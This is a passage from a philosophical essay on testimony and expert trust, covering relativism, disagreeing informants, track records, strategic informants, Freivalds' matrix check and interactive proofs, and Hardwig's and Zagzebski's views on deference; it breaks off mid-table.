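This defence is fair, but Ana and Ben could both use it equally well. Each could say that if their own historian is right, the other historian must be wrong, and nobody could show that either Ana or Ben had made a mistake. They would be no closer to settling their disagreement. Terrence Tilley objected that Alston leaves people who have to choose between religions with no rational grounds for choosing. Alston conceded this about religious experience, though he thought other considerations might favour one religion.

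In *Reply to Critics* (1995), Alston was inclined to drop his argument that it is practically rational to follow established practices. He thought this argument offered no neutral standpoint either, since its premises also come from established practices. He proposed instead that people have to start from the ways of forming beliefs they find themselves committed to, revising them to reduce contradictions and occasionally abandoning one. This is even closer to default acceptance, and it makes the starting point depend more openly on where a person grew up. However, Alston never concluded that there was no fact about which practices were reliable.

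### Is a community's approval all there is to justification?

Trust in experts can lead to relativism more directly. Few people understand general relativity, and fewer could set out the evidence for it, yet many are justified in believing it. Faulkner (2004), in *Relativism and our warrant for scientific theories*, considers explaining this with what he calls the community thesis, on which a belief is justified if and only if the community believes that it is. On this account, laypeople are justified in believing general relativity because their community accepts the theory as justified.

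According to Faulkner, Kusch's 2002 book *Knowledge by Agreement* treats the community thesis as a complete account of justification. On this view, being justified is a social status, a little like being married. Since communities can accept different things, relativism follows.

Default acceptance doesn't commit anyone to Kusch's view, though both explain how people can be justified in believing things they couldn't personally defend. Under Presumptive Right, Ana may believe a passing stranger even if Upton has no view about whether strangers are trustworthy. A non-reductionist can also say that Upton is mistaken about which beliefs are justified.

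Kusch's argument adapts Wittgenstein's remarks about rules. A person can follow a rule correctly only if there is a difference between being right and seeming right. Someone alone can't tell the two apart, because she has only her own impressions. Other people can tell her that she has made a mistake. Kusch concludes that, as far as being right goes, what seems right to almost everyone "is the most we can get".

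Faulkner replies that an isolated community is in the same position as an isolated person because it can't tell being right from seeming right to all its members. Outsiders sometimes can, as when people today judge that some earlier theory of atoms was unjustified. Kusch objects that this treats a group as if it were a large individual. Faulkner answers with the French dispute of about 1860 over spontaneous generation, the idea that living things can arise from non-living matter. Louis Pasteur's side rejected it and Félix Pouchet's side accepted it. France as a whole had no agreed view, so on Kusch's account a follower of Pasteur could be justified only as a member of Pasteur's group. Kusch therefore has to define communities by what their members agree on, and a group defined this way has a single view that can be mistaken, as an individual's can.

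Faulkner ends up with three kinds of justification, whereas Kusch has one. Ana may be justified as an individual because she trusts a historian her town respects. Upton may accept the historian's methods as sound. But the belief may still lack justification in the plain sense if the historian relies on a charter that any trained person would recognise as a forgery.

The Upton example shows that people can sensibly ask whether a community's standards are any good. It is less successful at showing that the answer is independent of every community, since anyone who judges Upton from outside also belongs to a community. Faulkner responds to this worry by imagining people who call a belief justified when it makes them happy or pleases the gods. He argues that they are assessing something other than justification, because evidence that believing a claim makes people happy does not support the claim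 itself. A relativist can answer that this assumes a particular understanding of belief, and Faulkner accepts that the argument then begs the question. In the end, he relies on the fact that people do care whether the evidence supports what they believe.

That won't persuade anyone who doesn't care what's true. But Ana and Ben both want to know which town is older, so neither could defend a belief about it by saying that it was pleasant to hold.

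### What each reply costs

The simplest way for non-reductionists to resist the inference from Ana and Ben's case to relativism is to distinguish justification from truth, as Pārthasārathimiśra did about the mother-of-pearl. Ana and Ben can both be justified even though one of them has always been wrong.

This blocks relativism about truth, but it makes justification a poorer guide to which town is older. If trusted informants in different places keep contradicting each other about a subject, most people who follow the default rule on that subject will be wrong. A non-reductionist who wants justified beliefs to be mostly true therefore has a reason to restrict the default to subjects on which informants in different communities usually agree, which would include street directions but exclude religious doctrine.

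#### Contact as a defeater

A non-reductionist can also say that the balance between Ana and Ben lasts only until they meet. Once Ana learns that an equally well-trained historian in Overton disagrees with hers, she has a reason to doubt her historian, and Ben has the same reason to doubt his.

This seems right about their case, though Alston would deny that it extends to religious practices. A drawback is that people can keep their beliefs justified by staying isolated. Ana's belief stays justified if she never crosses the mountains, and a town council could keep everyone's beliefs justified by closing the road. Non-reductionists could limit this by counting evidence that a person should have looked for, but then they must say how much searching is required.

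It is also unclear how much contact is enough. Kusch thinks an alternative system would unsettle him just as much if it were fictional, and that he could have written Alston's book himself as a novel. But if merely possible rivals were defeaters, nobody could keep a justified belief about anything, because anyone can imagine a town whose historian disagrees. The reply works only if a defeater requires actual disagreement, or at least a specific reason to expect it. Even then, most people know that other communities reject their religious and political views, so default acceptance would give them little support on those subjects.

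#### Only reliable informants give knowledge

Externalists can distinguish between the towns by whether their historians are reliable. If Upton's is careful and Overton's is a fraud, only Ana gains knowledge, even if everything seems the same to Ben. Alston's account of justification is also externalist, since Alston counts a belief as justified only if it rests on a reliable indication of its truth. If two religious practices contradict each other often enough, they can't both be reliable, so the members of at least one lack justification, even if it is rational for them to continue the practice.

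This defeats the claim that there is no further fact about which community is right. But the fact may not help Ana or Ben, because neither can tell which historian is the fraud. In other cases, the historians may be equally reliable. Suppose both are right about nine dates in ten, and this is one that Overton's historian got wrong. A theorist can still say that Ben lacks knowledge, since his belief is false, but not that his informant was less reliable.

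#### Accepting relativism

Kusch would accept the relativist conclusion. His argument bears on default acceptance because Boghossian tries to resist relativism with a principle much like default entitlement. Under this principle, which Boghossian calls Blind Entitlement, each thinker may use the system of standards he already has without first justifying the claim that it is correct. If so, a different coherent system would give him cause to doubt his own only if it actually existed and had impressive enough achievements.

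Kusch replies that Blind Entitlement permits a person to *use* his standards but not to think them absolutely correct. Describing his reaction to Alston's book, he says he admires Alston as a philosopher, finds his system coherent, and can't refute it without assuming standards that Alston rejects. Neither has reason to change sides, but Kusch no longer thinks that his standards are uniquely right. He argues that relativism is the response that requires each of them to change least.

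Kusch is right that being entitled to use a standard doesn't prove it correct. But his experience with Alston supports humility more than relativism. Two people may be unable to show which of them is right, because the question is hard or because they lack a common starting point, even when there is an answer. To rule that out, Kusch needs the premise that absolute facts about justification would have to be discoverable. This premise has some appeal, since a standard nobody could recognise would be a strange guide to belief. He also needs to deny that people can discover such facts by using their own standards. Non-reductionists already think a person can be justified without first certifying her source, so they have a reason to resist this second premise. Default acceptance therefore gives some support to relativism's opponents.

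Accepting relativism also creates a problem for the hearer. Suppose someone in Upton says that the town has always been careless about forged charters. On the community thesis, if Upton rejects her criticism, the town's beliefs remain justified and she is wrong. Faulkner mentions that the thesis needs adjusting so that experts can change an accepted theory. A relativist could judge Upton by her standards, but would then have to count her as a community of one, and Kusch thinks such an isolated person can't follow a rule correctly.

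### When neither hearer can judge

Ana and Ben would do best to compare evidence when they meet. If they were as capable as their historians, they could read the charters together and perhaps discover that one of the charters had a false date. But neither reads Latin, so they can compare only their historians' contradictory claims.

Suppose each historian is right about such questions 90 per cent of the time, they make their mistakes independently, and Ana had no view beforehand. When they disagree about which town is older, the probability that Upton's historian is right falls to 50 per cent. If both were right 99 per cent of the time, they would disagree about 2 per cent of questions instead of 18 per cent, but the probability after a disagreement would still be 50 per cent. Greater ability therefore makes disagreement rarer, but it doesn't help the hearer decide which historian to believe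 when they disagree.

If Ana knew that Upton's historian was right 95 per cent of the time and Overton's 90 per cent, she could be about 68 per cent confident that Upton's was right here. Without some way of comparing them, she should suspend belief. That is easy when the question is which town is older, but harder for a patient whose surgeons disagree about whether she needs an operation this week. She can suspend belief about which surgeon is right, but she must either have the operation or not, and she may have to decide by asking which mistake would be worse.

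### Who speaks first

On Monday, Dr Hale tells his patient Nora that her tumour is benign, and she believes him. On Tuesday, Dr Marsh tells her that it is malignant. Read literally, Presumptive Right seems to let her ignore Marsh. Her justified belief that the tumour is benign is a rebutting defeater for Marsh's statement, so his statement doesn't justify her in believing him. One might think that it therefore can't count against Hale's. If she had seen Marsh first, she would have been justified in believing that the tumour was malignant.

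It would be absurd for Nora's justification to depend on the order of her appointments, since she ends up with the same two statements either way. A non-reductionist can avoid this by treating each doctor's statement as a reason that still has weight when something opposes it. If each statement multiplies the odds of what it asserts by nine, Nora is 90 per cent confident in the first doctor's statement after Monday and back at 50 after Tuesday, whichever doctor she sees first. But default acceptance can then no longer be a simple permission to believe. When informants disagree, the hearer has to decide how much weight to give each one, and if she knows nothing about them she can only treat them as equals.

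Kumārila faced a related problem about overriding cognitions. The worry, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is that a person with two contradictory cognitions could just as well suspect the later one as the earlier. Kumārila answered that a later cognition overrides an earlier one only if it strikes the person as doing so. This works for someone who picks up the "silver" and feels that it is shell. But in Nora's case, it favours whichever doctor impresses her more, and a very capable speaker may impress her without being right.

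Order can matter in another way that is harder to remove, because informants also teach people how to judge other informants. Years ago, Ana's historian may have told her that charters with green seals are forgeries, while Ben's told him that green seals show that a charter came from the royal court. If they are now shown a charter with a green seal, Ana has a reason to reject it and Ben has a reason to accept it. They acquired different standards by following the same default rule. Boghossian could say that these standards rest on ordinary evidence, so people can debate them rationally. The historians could do that by comparing seals, but Ana and Ben would have to take somebody's word for the result.

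### Discrediting critics in advance

An informant can use this deliberately. In *Evidential Preemption* (2021), the philosopher Endre Begby discusses speakers who make a claim and warn the hearer that she will later meet evidence against it. They want her to treat that evidence as misleading, or as something the speaker has already taken into account, rather than to become more cautious.

Suppose Hale tells Nora on Monday that Marsh will say her tumour is malignant, because Marsh tells everyone this to sell operations. If Marsh is honest, he might give this diagnosis to 90 per cent of patients with malignant tumours and 10 per cent of those with benign ones. His diagnosis would then multiply the odds of malignancy by nine. But if Nora believes that he gives it to everyone, it leaves the odds unchanged. When Marsh gives her the diagnosis on Tuesday, Nora may even trust Hale more, because his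 prediction came true.

Nora hasn't reasoned badly. She accepted both Hale's diagnosis and his warning by default, and the warning gave her an undercutting defeater for Marsh's diagnosis. If Marsh then tells her that Hale is lying about him, she already has a reason to discount that too. Had she seen Marsh first, he could have given her the same kind of reason to discount Hale. Giving both diagnoses some weight no longer makes the order irrelevant, unless she also asks how much weight each warning would deserve if she hadn't heard the other doctor.

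The same technique can make contact between communities useless. If each historian has warned their own town that the other historian is a forger, Ana and Ben may tell each other everything they know and both end up more confident than before.

Begby calls the manipulative use of advance warnings "epistemic grooming", but he also thinks that such warnings can help people with limited knowledge. A pharmacist who knows that a customer will soon read false claims about a vaccine helps her by explaining beforehand why they are false. A hearer who refused all such warnings would be easier for a fraud to mislead. But an honest expert and a dishonest one can use the same words in their warnings, and a much less capable hearer may not be able to tell whether the reasons behind them are good.

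She can at least notice that if she accepts Hale's warning that Marsh lies to everyone, she loses the person most likely to find Hale's mistakes. Accepting Hale's diagnosis would still leave Marsh free to correct it. This is a reason not to accept claims that discredit a speaker's critics by default, and to ask for support that doesn't come from the speaker. Marsh's other patients, for example, could tell Nora whether he always recommends an operation. The pharmacist's customer would have to make a similar effort, and would sometimes be slower to believe something true.

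Default acceptance doesn't lead to relativism, even when the informant is much more capable than the hearer. One of the towns is older, and one of the doctors is wrong about the tumour, whatever their hearers are justified in believing. But if a hearer can't assess her informants, what she is justified in believing may depend on which town she was born in or which doctor she happened to see first. If her first informant has discredited the others, hearing from them may not correct her mistake.

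## Do successful checks justify trust in claims that cannot be checked?

Nora's two doctors disagree about her tumour, so default acceptance can't tell her which one to believe. She needs evidence about the doctors themselves, and Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked what evidence someone in her position could get. John Hardwig had described a layperson's reliance on an expert as necessarily blind, and Goldman wanted to show that it need not be. Goldman's "novice" must choose between two people who both claim to know, but she has no opinions about the subject, or none she trusts enough to use, and no time to become an expert.

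Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

- the arguments each expert gives for his own view and against his rival's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what third parties think of their expertise, including their degrees and licences
- their interests and biases
- their past record of being right

### Which evidence survives a wide gap

As the gap between novice and expert widens, the novice first loses the ability to judge the experts' arguments. Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" for her if she can't tell whether it is true, and "exoteric" if she can. Most of the premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, and she is poorly equipped to judge whether they support his conclusion. Goldman thinks she can still learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, the best explanation may be that the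 first knows more. But Goldman admits that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. A speaker who reasons far better than both his opponent and his audience could probably win whichever side he argued.

Agreement among experts is a better reason for trust, provided that they formed their opinions independently. If a novice has no view on a question and an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time answers yes, she should be 80 per cent confident in that answer. If a second expert with the same record independently agrees, her confidence should rise to about 94 per cent. If the second expert only repeats whatever the first believes, it should stay at 80 per cent. Goldman shows that the second opinion adds nothing even if the second expert agrees only some of the time, as long as he is just as likely to go along with a false opinion as with a true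 one.

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady replies that this principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Disciples can count in at least one way. If thousands of people compared several teachers and chose to follow the one who was most often right, their number is evidence about the teacher, though it adds no separate evidence about his latest claim. To use this evidence, the novice would have to know how they chose, which is often as hard to find out as who is right.

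Degrees and licences have a similar limit, because they are based on what other experts were able to assess. An examining board can certify that a candidate knows what the examiners know, but if he is far ahead of them, they can't certify any knowledge beyond their own.

An expert's interests are easier for an outsider to judge. Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues examined published reports on new cancer drugs. They found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, but in only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may prefer to fund research on drugs they expect to do well, so dishonesty needn't explain the whole difference. But a reader who knows no pharmacology can still see why it matters who paid. A bias shared by everyone in a field is harder for her to detect, since each biased expert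 will seem to confirm the others.

### The eclipse

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. But to know how often the expert has been right, the novice needs to know the right answers, and she doesn't.

His solution is that a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in the year 2000 can only guess whether this is true, but anyone outdoors in Santa Fe on the day will be able to tell. If an astronomer keeps making predictions that novices can't assess at the time, and they keep coming true, novices can infer that she has some way of knowing that they lack, even if they don't understand what it is.

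A driver who doesn't know why her car won't start can likewise see that it starts after the mechanic has worked on it. Luck is unlikely to explain a success when there were many possible answers, as when a doctor picks an effective medicine out of tens of thousands. Goldman adds that once novices have identified a few real experts in this way, they have some reason to trust the people those experts train or recommend.

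Leefmann and Lesle object in *Knowledge from Scientific Expert Testimony without Epistemic Trust* that a patient's recovery is poor evidence for her doctor's diagnosis, since the doctor may only have guessed. As with Jayanta's patient, the evidence improves once many people have recovered.

But nobody who heard the prediction in 2000 is likely to see the eclipse of 2130. A novice who believes the prediction now must be relying on the astronomer's success with earlier eclipses. That seems reasonable, because the same calculations produce both sets of dates, and the astronomer has no reason to be less careful about 2130. Still, every use of a track record takes a step from claims the hearer has checked to one she hasn't. The Nyāya argument from working medicines to the promise of heaven took a much longer step.

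### Calibration and cognitive islands

In a 1993 book that Goldman summarises, Philip Kitcher described two ways for scientists to judge one another. In direct calibration, a scientist compares a colleague's opinions with her own on the same subject. In indirect calibration, she assesses someone whose work she can't judge herself, using the opinions of other scientists she has already calibrated directly. Both methods start from what she already believes about the subject, so a complete novice can't use either.

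The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, argues that a novice can do something similar by moving from one field to another. He calls a field "obvious" if it produces successes that an average adult can recognise. Aeronautical engineering is one, since planes rarely fall down. A field is "subtle" if only experts can tell good results from bad. Nguyen says that he couldn't distinguish a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage. Particle physics is probably subtle as well, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. So an outsider has some reason to trust the physicists because the engineers do. (This supports only the physics that reactors depend on. They would run just as well if physicists were wrong about the first second of the universe.)

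Some fields may be both subtle and unconnected to any obvious field, so that a person would need expertise to recognise an expert in them. Nguyen calls these fields "cognitive islands" and suggests morality and aesthetics as likely examples.

Michael Cholbi was pessimistic about moral advice because he thought the people who need a moral expert are the ones who can't recognise one. Nguyen replies that most people are neither complete novices nor perfect experts. In one of his cases, a student's academic adviser keeps producing arguments against the student's considered views. After thinking them over, the student usually decides that the adviser's arguments are better than his own. This gives him evidence that the adviser is the better thinker, even though he used only his own judgement to get it.

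The drawback is that a hearer with bad judgement will choose bad advisers, who will then confirm her mistakes. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and points out that it can happen without laziness or malice. For example, a committed racist who sincerely looks for moral guidance will probably find it in other racists.

Nguyen's case of the adviser also depends on the gap between adviser and student being modest. The student can follow the argument once someone has explained it to him. If he couldn't, he would be unable to tell a superior thinker from a confident crank unless some result turned up that he could recognise. A field can therefore be an island in practice for a hearer who is far enough behind, even if it isn't one for most people.

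### What fifty correct answers show

In simple cases, a hearer can calculate how much a good record supports. Suppose a historian has written an encyclopedia with 10,000 dated entries. A reader who knows nothing about the period picks fifty entries at random, looks up each date in the archives, and finds all fifty correct. If 6 per cent of the entries were wrong, the chance of this result would be less than 5 per cent, because 0.94 to the power of 50 is about 0.045. She can therefore conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 6 per cent. This confidence level means that, whatever the true error rate is, a bound calculated this way will be too low at most one time in twenty.

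Establishing a smaller error rate takes many more checks. She would need about 300 correct entries in a row to conclude that the error rate is below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to conclude that it is below 0.1 per cent.

The calculation holds however competent or honest the historian is. It requires only that he had finished the encyclopedia before she chose her entries, and that every entry had the same chance of being chosen. Under those conditions, her fifty checks are also evidence about the 9,950 entries she will never look at.

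Now suppose that 2,000 of the entries concern events for which no other record survives. If she draws one of these, she can't check it, so she puts it back and draws another. Her sample then comes only from the 8,000 entries she could have checked. Her 6 per cent therefore applies only to those, and the other 2,000 might all be wrong.

She could argue that the same historian wrote all of them and was evidently careful. This argument is sensible if the main danger is carelessness, since someone careless about unrecorded events will probably be careless about recorded ones too. It is much less convincing if he knew which dates anyone could look up.

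### An informant who knows what can be checked

Suppose the reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the historian is a strategic informant, who gets every checkable date right but is unreliable about the rest, and an 80 per cent chance that he is sincere and always right. All fifty checks will succeed in either case, so their success is no evidence for either possibility. She should still think there is a 20 per cent chance that he is strategic, whether fifty checks succeed or five thousand.

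If a strategic historian gets half of the uncheckable dates right, the probability that any one of them is correct is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90 per cent, the same as before she went to the archives.

In practice, a good record usually does make people more confident, because it rules out incompetence. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that the reader also considers a third possibility, that the historian is honest but gets one date in ten wrong, whether or not anyone can check it.

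| | Before the checks | After fifty successes |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere and always right | 40% | 66% |
| Sincere but wrong one time in ten | 40% | 0.3% |
| Strategic | 20% | 33% |
| Chance that an uncheckable date is correct | 86% | 83% |

An honest but fallible historian would almost certainly have got at least one of the fifty checked dates wrong, so the reader can conclude that this historian is very unlikely to be of that kind. Much of the probability she gave to that possibility shifts to the possibility that he is strategic, and a strategic historian is less reliable than an honest but fallible one on dates that can't be checked. She should now trust those dates slightly less than she did before he passed every check.

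This depends on her starting suspicions. If she had given the strategic historian only a 2 per cent chance and divided the rest equally, the same fifty successes would have raised her confidence in an uncheckable date from 94 to 98 per cent. For most human experts, 2 per cent is probably closer to the truth, and people are right to let a good record count. But a strategic informant has to know what his hearer can check and avoid slips, and a less capable one would sometimes misjudge this and get caught. The more capable an informant is relative to his hearer, the less a clean record counts as evidence that he isn't strategic.

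The reader needs evidence that the two kinds of historian would produce at different rates. Several things could provide it.

- **Checks he couldn't foresee.** Say a builder finds a chest of parish registers that everyone thought had burned, and they cover five of the "uncheckable" dates. A sincere and accurate historian would have all five right, while the strategic one would manage this one time in 32. If all five are correct, the chance that he is strategic falls from 20 per cent to under 1.
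- **Someone else who can check.** A rival historian may be able to test entries that the reader can't. This works only if the first historian didn't expect it, or if the rival's scrutiny was enough to keep him honest.
- **Separate questioning.** The reader can ask two historians about the same unrecorded event when neither knows what the other will answer. Invented details seldom match. However, two very capable informants might both work out which falsehood the other would choose.
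- **What he stands to gain.** If his uncheckable entries all happen to flatter the family that paid for the encyclopedia, she has a reason for suspicion that doesn't require any history.

Surprise checks can also miss rare lies. If a strategic historian falsified one uncheckable date in a hundred, fifty surprise checks with no errors would lower the reader's suspicion only from 20 per cent to about 13 per cent. He might well lie only in the entry that mattered most.

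### When checking is easier than discovering

So far, checking a claim has meant looking up the answer. But a hearer can sometimes check an answer she could not have found herself. Few people could say offhand which two whole numbers, other than 1 and 8,051, multiply to give 8,051. Anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm that 83 and 97 do, whether or not the person who suggested them is trustworthy.

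The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Mārtiņš Freivalds devised a method that shows how far this can go. It concerns matrices, which are grids of numbers. To multiply a matrix by a column of numbers, one multiplies the entries in each row by the corresponding numbers in the column and adds up the results for that row. To multiply two matrices, one does this for every column of the second. For two matrices with a thousand rows and a thousand columns each, this schoolbook method takes about a billion multiplications.

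Suppose an informant has multiplied two such matrices, A and B, and claims that the product is C. The hearer can test the claim as follows.

1. She tosses a coin for each column of C and writes down 1 for heads and 0 for tails. This gives her a random column of ones and zeros, *r*.
2. She multiplies B by *r*, and then multiplies A by the result.
3. She multiplies C by *r*.
4. If the two results differ, C is wrong. If they agree, she tosses the coins again and repeats the test.

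For example, if A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2), the correct product has the rows (4, 4) and (10, 8). Suppose the informant's answer, C, gives the second row as (10, 9). If the hearer's coin tosses produce the column (0, 1), she gets (4, 8) from A and B but (4, 9) from C, so she finds the mistake. If they produce (1, 0), she gets (4, 10) both times and misses it. Two of the four columns she could have tossed expose the mistake.

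A wrong answer has at most an even chance of passing, however large the matrices are. Suppose the hearer has tossed every coin except the one for a column with a wrong entry. The last toss decides whether she adds that entry's error to its row's total. The two outcomes give different totals, so at most one can hide the mistake.

A wrong product has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty trials, each with new coin flips. For the thousand-by-thousand matrices, twenty trials take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion, and the difference grows with the size of the matrices.

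The one-in-a-million figure is the chance that a wrong answer passes, which differs from the chance that an answer that has passed is wrong. If 99 in 100 of an informant's products were wrong, about one in ten thousand of those that passed would still be wrong. Even with an informant this unreliable, that is good enough for most purposes.

The hearer's fifty checks on the encyclopedia couldn't distinguish a sincere historian from a strategic one. Here she doesn't need to, because the error rate depends only on her own coin tosses, as long as the informant has to answer before she makes them. A brilliant but dishonest informant has no better chance of getting a wrong answer past her than an honest but incompetent one. If he knew in advance that the coins would come up (1, 1), he could give the second row as (11, 7). Both entries are wrong, but they add up to the correct total of 18, so she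 wouldn't notice the error.

### Interactive proofs

In Freivalds' test, the informant gives only one answer. A hearer can check much more if she can keep asking questions. In a well-known illustration, a colour-blind woman has two billiard balls that look identical to her. A friend says that one is red and the other green. She puts the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and brings them out. Then she asks him whether she swapped them. If the balls were identical, he could only guess, and he would have less than one chance in a million of being right twenty times in a row. If he is right all twenty times, she can be confident that the balls differ, although she still can't see any difference.

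Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced a general theory of such exchanges in 1985. In an interactive proof, a "prover" with unlimited computing power tries to convince a "verifier" with very little. The verifier follows the rules, but the prover may not. The procedure must let an honest prover convince the verifier of a true statement, while giving even a dishonest prover only a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

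These conditions almost exactly match the hearer's situation. Building on work by several others, Adi Shamir proved that a verifier with modest time can check the answer to any problem a computer could solve with modest memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe. One example is whether a player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex on a very large board. Computer scientists have also found ways to rewrite a proof so that a verifier who reads only a few randomly chosen parts will probably notice if the proof is faulty.

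A hearer can sometimes check an informant who is far more capable than she is, but only under restrictive conditions.

The verifier must hide each random choice until the prover has committed himself to the answer it will test. The friend with the billiard balls could cheat if he saw a reflection of the woman's hands. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser later showed that the verifier can always use a procedure in which she reveals each coin toss as she makes it, so complete secrecy isn't essential.

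A more serious restriction is that the claim must have an exact formal meaning. Even the billiard-ball test shows only that the friend can tell the balls apart. He might be going by a scratch on one of two green balls. A patient who asks whether an operation will help her has no mathematical statement to test, and any statement written for her would include assumptions about her body that no proof could confirm. The informant might choose the numbers that go into a calculation and then prove only that the calculation is correct.

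Passing one of these tests also gives the hearer little evidence about the informant's other claims. A surgeon who proved to a patient that he could multiply enormous matrices would show considerable ability, but he could do so even if he meant to lie to her about the operation.

In mathematics, the formal restriction matters less than it once did. Nguyen's example of a subtle field was number theory, but a computer program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. People now check some AI-generated proofs this way. The reader still has to check that the formal theorem is the one she cares about.

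### Is it still testimony?

When the hearer has tested C twenty times, her belief that it is the product of A and B doesn't seem to depend on the informant's word. She would be just as confident if she had found C on a scrap of paper. The informant saved her from calculating C, but her justification comes from her own arithmetic. Reductionists and non-reductionists have nothing to disagree about here, since neither requires her to trust whoever made the claim.

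The billiard balls are a slightly different case because the woman does need her friend's answers, but she still doesn't take his word for anything. Like a customs officer watching a trained dog pick out a suitcase, she treats his answers as behaviour that would be hard to explain unless there were something to detect.

The reader of the encyclopedia still depends on testimony for the entries she didn't look up. Her checks give her the positive reasons that reductionists ask for, though if the archives' records are themselves testimony, a strict reductionist will ask what supports them. For the 2,000 entries outside her sample, she has only her initial default entitlement and whatever she can infer from the historian's character.

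Leefmann and Lesle use a similar distinction against Goldman. They argue that a patient who waits to see whether her treatment works doesn't gain the sort of knowledge people want from experts, which is a stable belief that they can defend to others with reasons. This objection is fair if she waits for the outcome before believing anything, because by then she can observe the result for herself. But Goldman mainly uses past successes to support belief in the next thing the expert says, before anyone knows how it will turn out. A driver whose mechanic has been right twenty times can cite that record as her reason for believing him about the brakes.

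Checking a claim often requires trusting testimony about the method of checking. A hearer can follow the argument about the last coin and see for herself why Freivalds' test works. Very few people could do the same for Shamir's theorem. Anyone else who relied on it to check a claim would be taking mathematicians' word that the method was sound. She would be depending on people who had no part in the informant's claim and whose work many others had examined. That is usually better than depending on the informant, though a sufficiently capable informant might know of a flaw in the method that none of them had noticed.

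### Checks that nobody makes

People seldom check most of what they could. Goldman is somewhat reassured that novices can verify experts' records "at least in principle", though he acknowledges that a juror can't go out and investigate the witnesses. This is a reasonable reply to Hardwig's claim that reliance on experts must be blind, but it is less clear why a check that a hearer could have made but didn't should support her belief.

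One reason to trust a claim without checking it is that someone else may be checking it. Nguyen discusses Sanford Goldberg's idea that people can learn from silence. A person can know that no meteor hit a major city yesterday without looking into it, because somebody would have told her by now. This works only if other people are in a position to notice such things and are willing and able to pass on the news. Under the same conditions, the silence of a surgeon's colleagues can reassure his patient.

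The possibility of a check may also change what the informant says. Suppose a dishonest adviser gains £1,000 from each lie he gets away with, and his client investigates one claim in twenty, chosen at random. He gets away with nineteen lies in twenty, so before any penalty he gains an average of £950 per lie. If being caught costs him more than £19,000, he loses money on average by lying. The nineteen unchecked claims are more likely to be true because he couldn't tell which one she would pick. Like the social penalties for lying, though, random checks don't deter lies that nobody could ever investigate.

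The threat of a check gives an informant a reason to be honest only if he believes the hearer might carry it out. Suppose two clients have equally dishonest advisers. One client has a cabinet containing every receipt and bank statement, and the other lost her papers in a flood. If the first client never opens the cabinet, and her adviser knows that she never will, he has no more reason to tell the truth than the other adviser has. Her only advantage is that she can open the cabinet if something makes her suspicious.

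## Should a hearer set aside their own judgement for a better informant?

Suppose a client spends an afternoon reading her pension statements and concludes that her adviser is wrong about her pension. He has worked on pensions for thirty years, so the mistake may well be hers. If she trusts her own conclusion over his, she could end up worse off than if she had never read the statements.

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that thinking for oneself can be the less rational choice. He believed many things without having the evidence for them, for example that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He had time to investigate any one of these beliefs, but not all of them. A person who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with crude and untested beliefs. More time wouldn't help with some subjects. Hardwig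 had struggled with first-year calculus and doubted he could ever follow the evidence for relativity.

Hardwig's solution is that a layperson has good reason to believe something if she has good reason to believe that an expert has good reason to believe it. She needn't know what the expert's reasons are. She can raise objections, but the expert decides whether they are any good, because only he understands what bears on the question. She may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems good to her. Hardwig thought that a patient shouldn't read up on her illness and then diagnose herself, even if her doctors disagree.

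Hardwig allowed one important exception, that a layperson may refuse to defer if she has reason to think the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying or is protecting his colleagues. He noted that such suspicions matter more to her than to the expert's peers, who can test the expert's arguments and will find him out.

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't have known how the team arrived at a particular number in it. If deferring were irrational, most of them would not have been justified in believing their own paper.

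### Preemption

Hardwig doesn't say exactly what should happen to the reasons a hearer already has, but Linda Zagzebski proposed an answer in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. Her preemption thesis, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that an authority's testimony that p gives the hearer a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to p and is not simply added to them".

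Zagzebski took the idea from Joseph Raz's work on political authority. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light because the law requires it. She may also be in a hurry and worried about a fine, but she doesn't weigh the two against each other. Similarly, the client would remember her own calculation but give it no weight. Zagzebski thinks this is justified if the hearer judges, using her faculties as well as she can, that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself.

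Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, defend a more limited version that relies on undercutting defeaters. When a layperson learns what an authority believes, she gains a reason to believe it too. She also gains a reason to think the authority has already evaluated her evidence, and done so better than she could, so she should stop relying on that evidence directly.

Suppose a doctor has heard a patient's cough and is 80 per cent confident that the patient has pneumonia. The patient thinks the cough doubles the odds of pneumonia, so she raises the doctor's figure to 89 per cent. But the doctor had already taken the cough into account, so the patient has counted it twice.

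In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann (2021) adds three conditions. The hearer must have no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on considerations from outside his field, or that the evidence permits more than one reasonable answer. If the patient never told the doctor that her whole family has the same cough, his opinion doesn't replace that evidence.

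### The track-record argument

Raz's main argument for preemption is that it gives better results. Suppose a hearer knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes than she does about some range of questions. She makes up her own mind first, and when they disagree she gives his answer some extra weight. In the cases where this changes her mind, her error rate falls to his, but in the rest it stays higher. So she would do best to follow him every time.

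Take a set of yes/no questions on which the authority is right 95 per cent of the time and the hearer 70 per cent. Suppose also that they make their mistakes independently. On average, 200 questions would turn out like this:

| | Authority right | Authority wrong |
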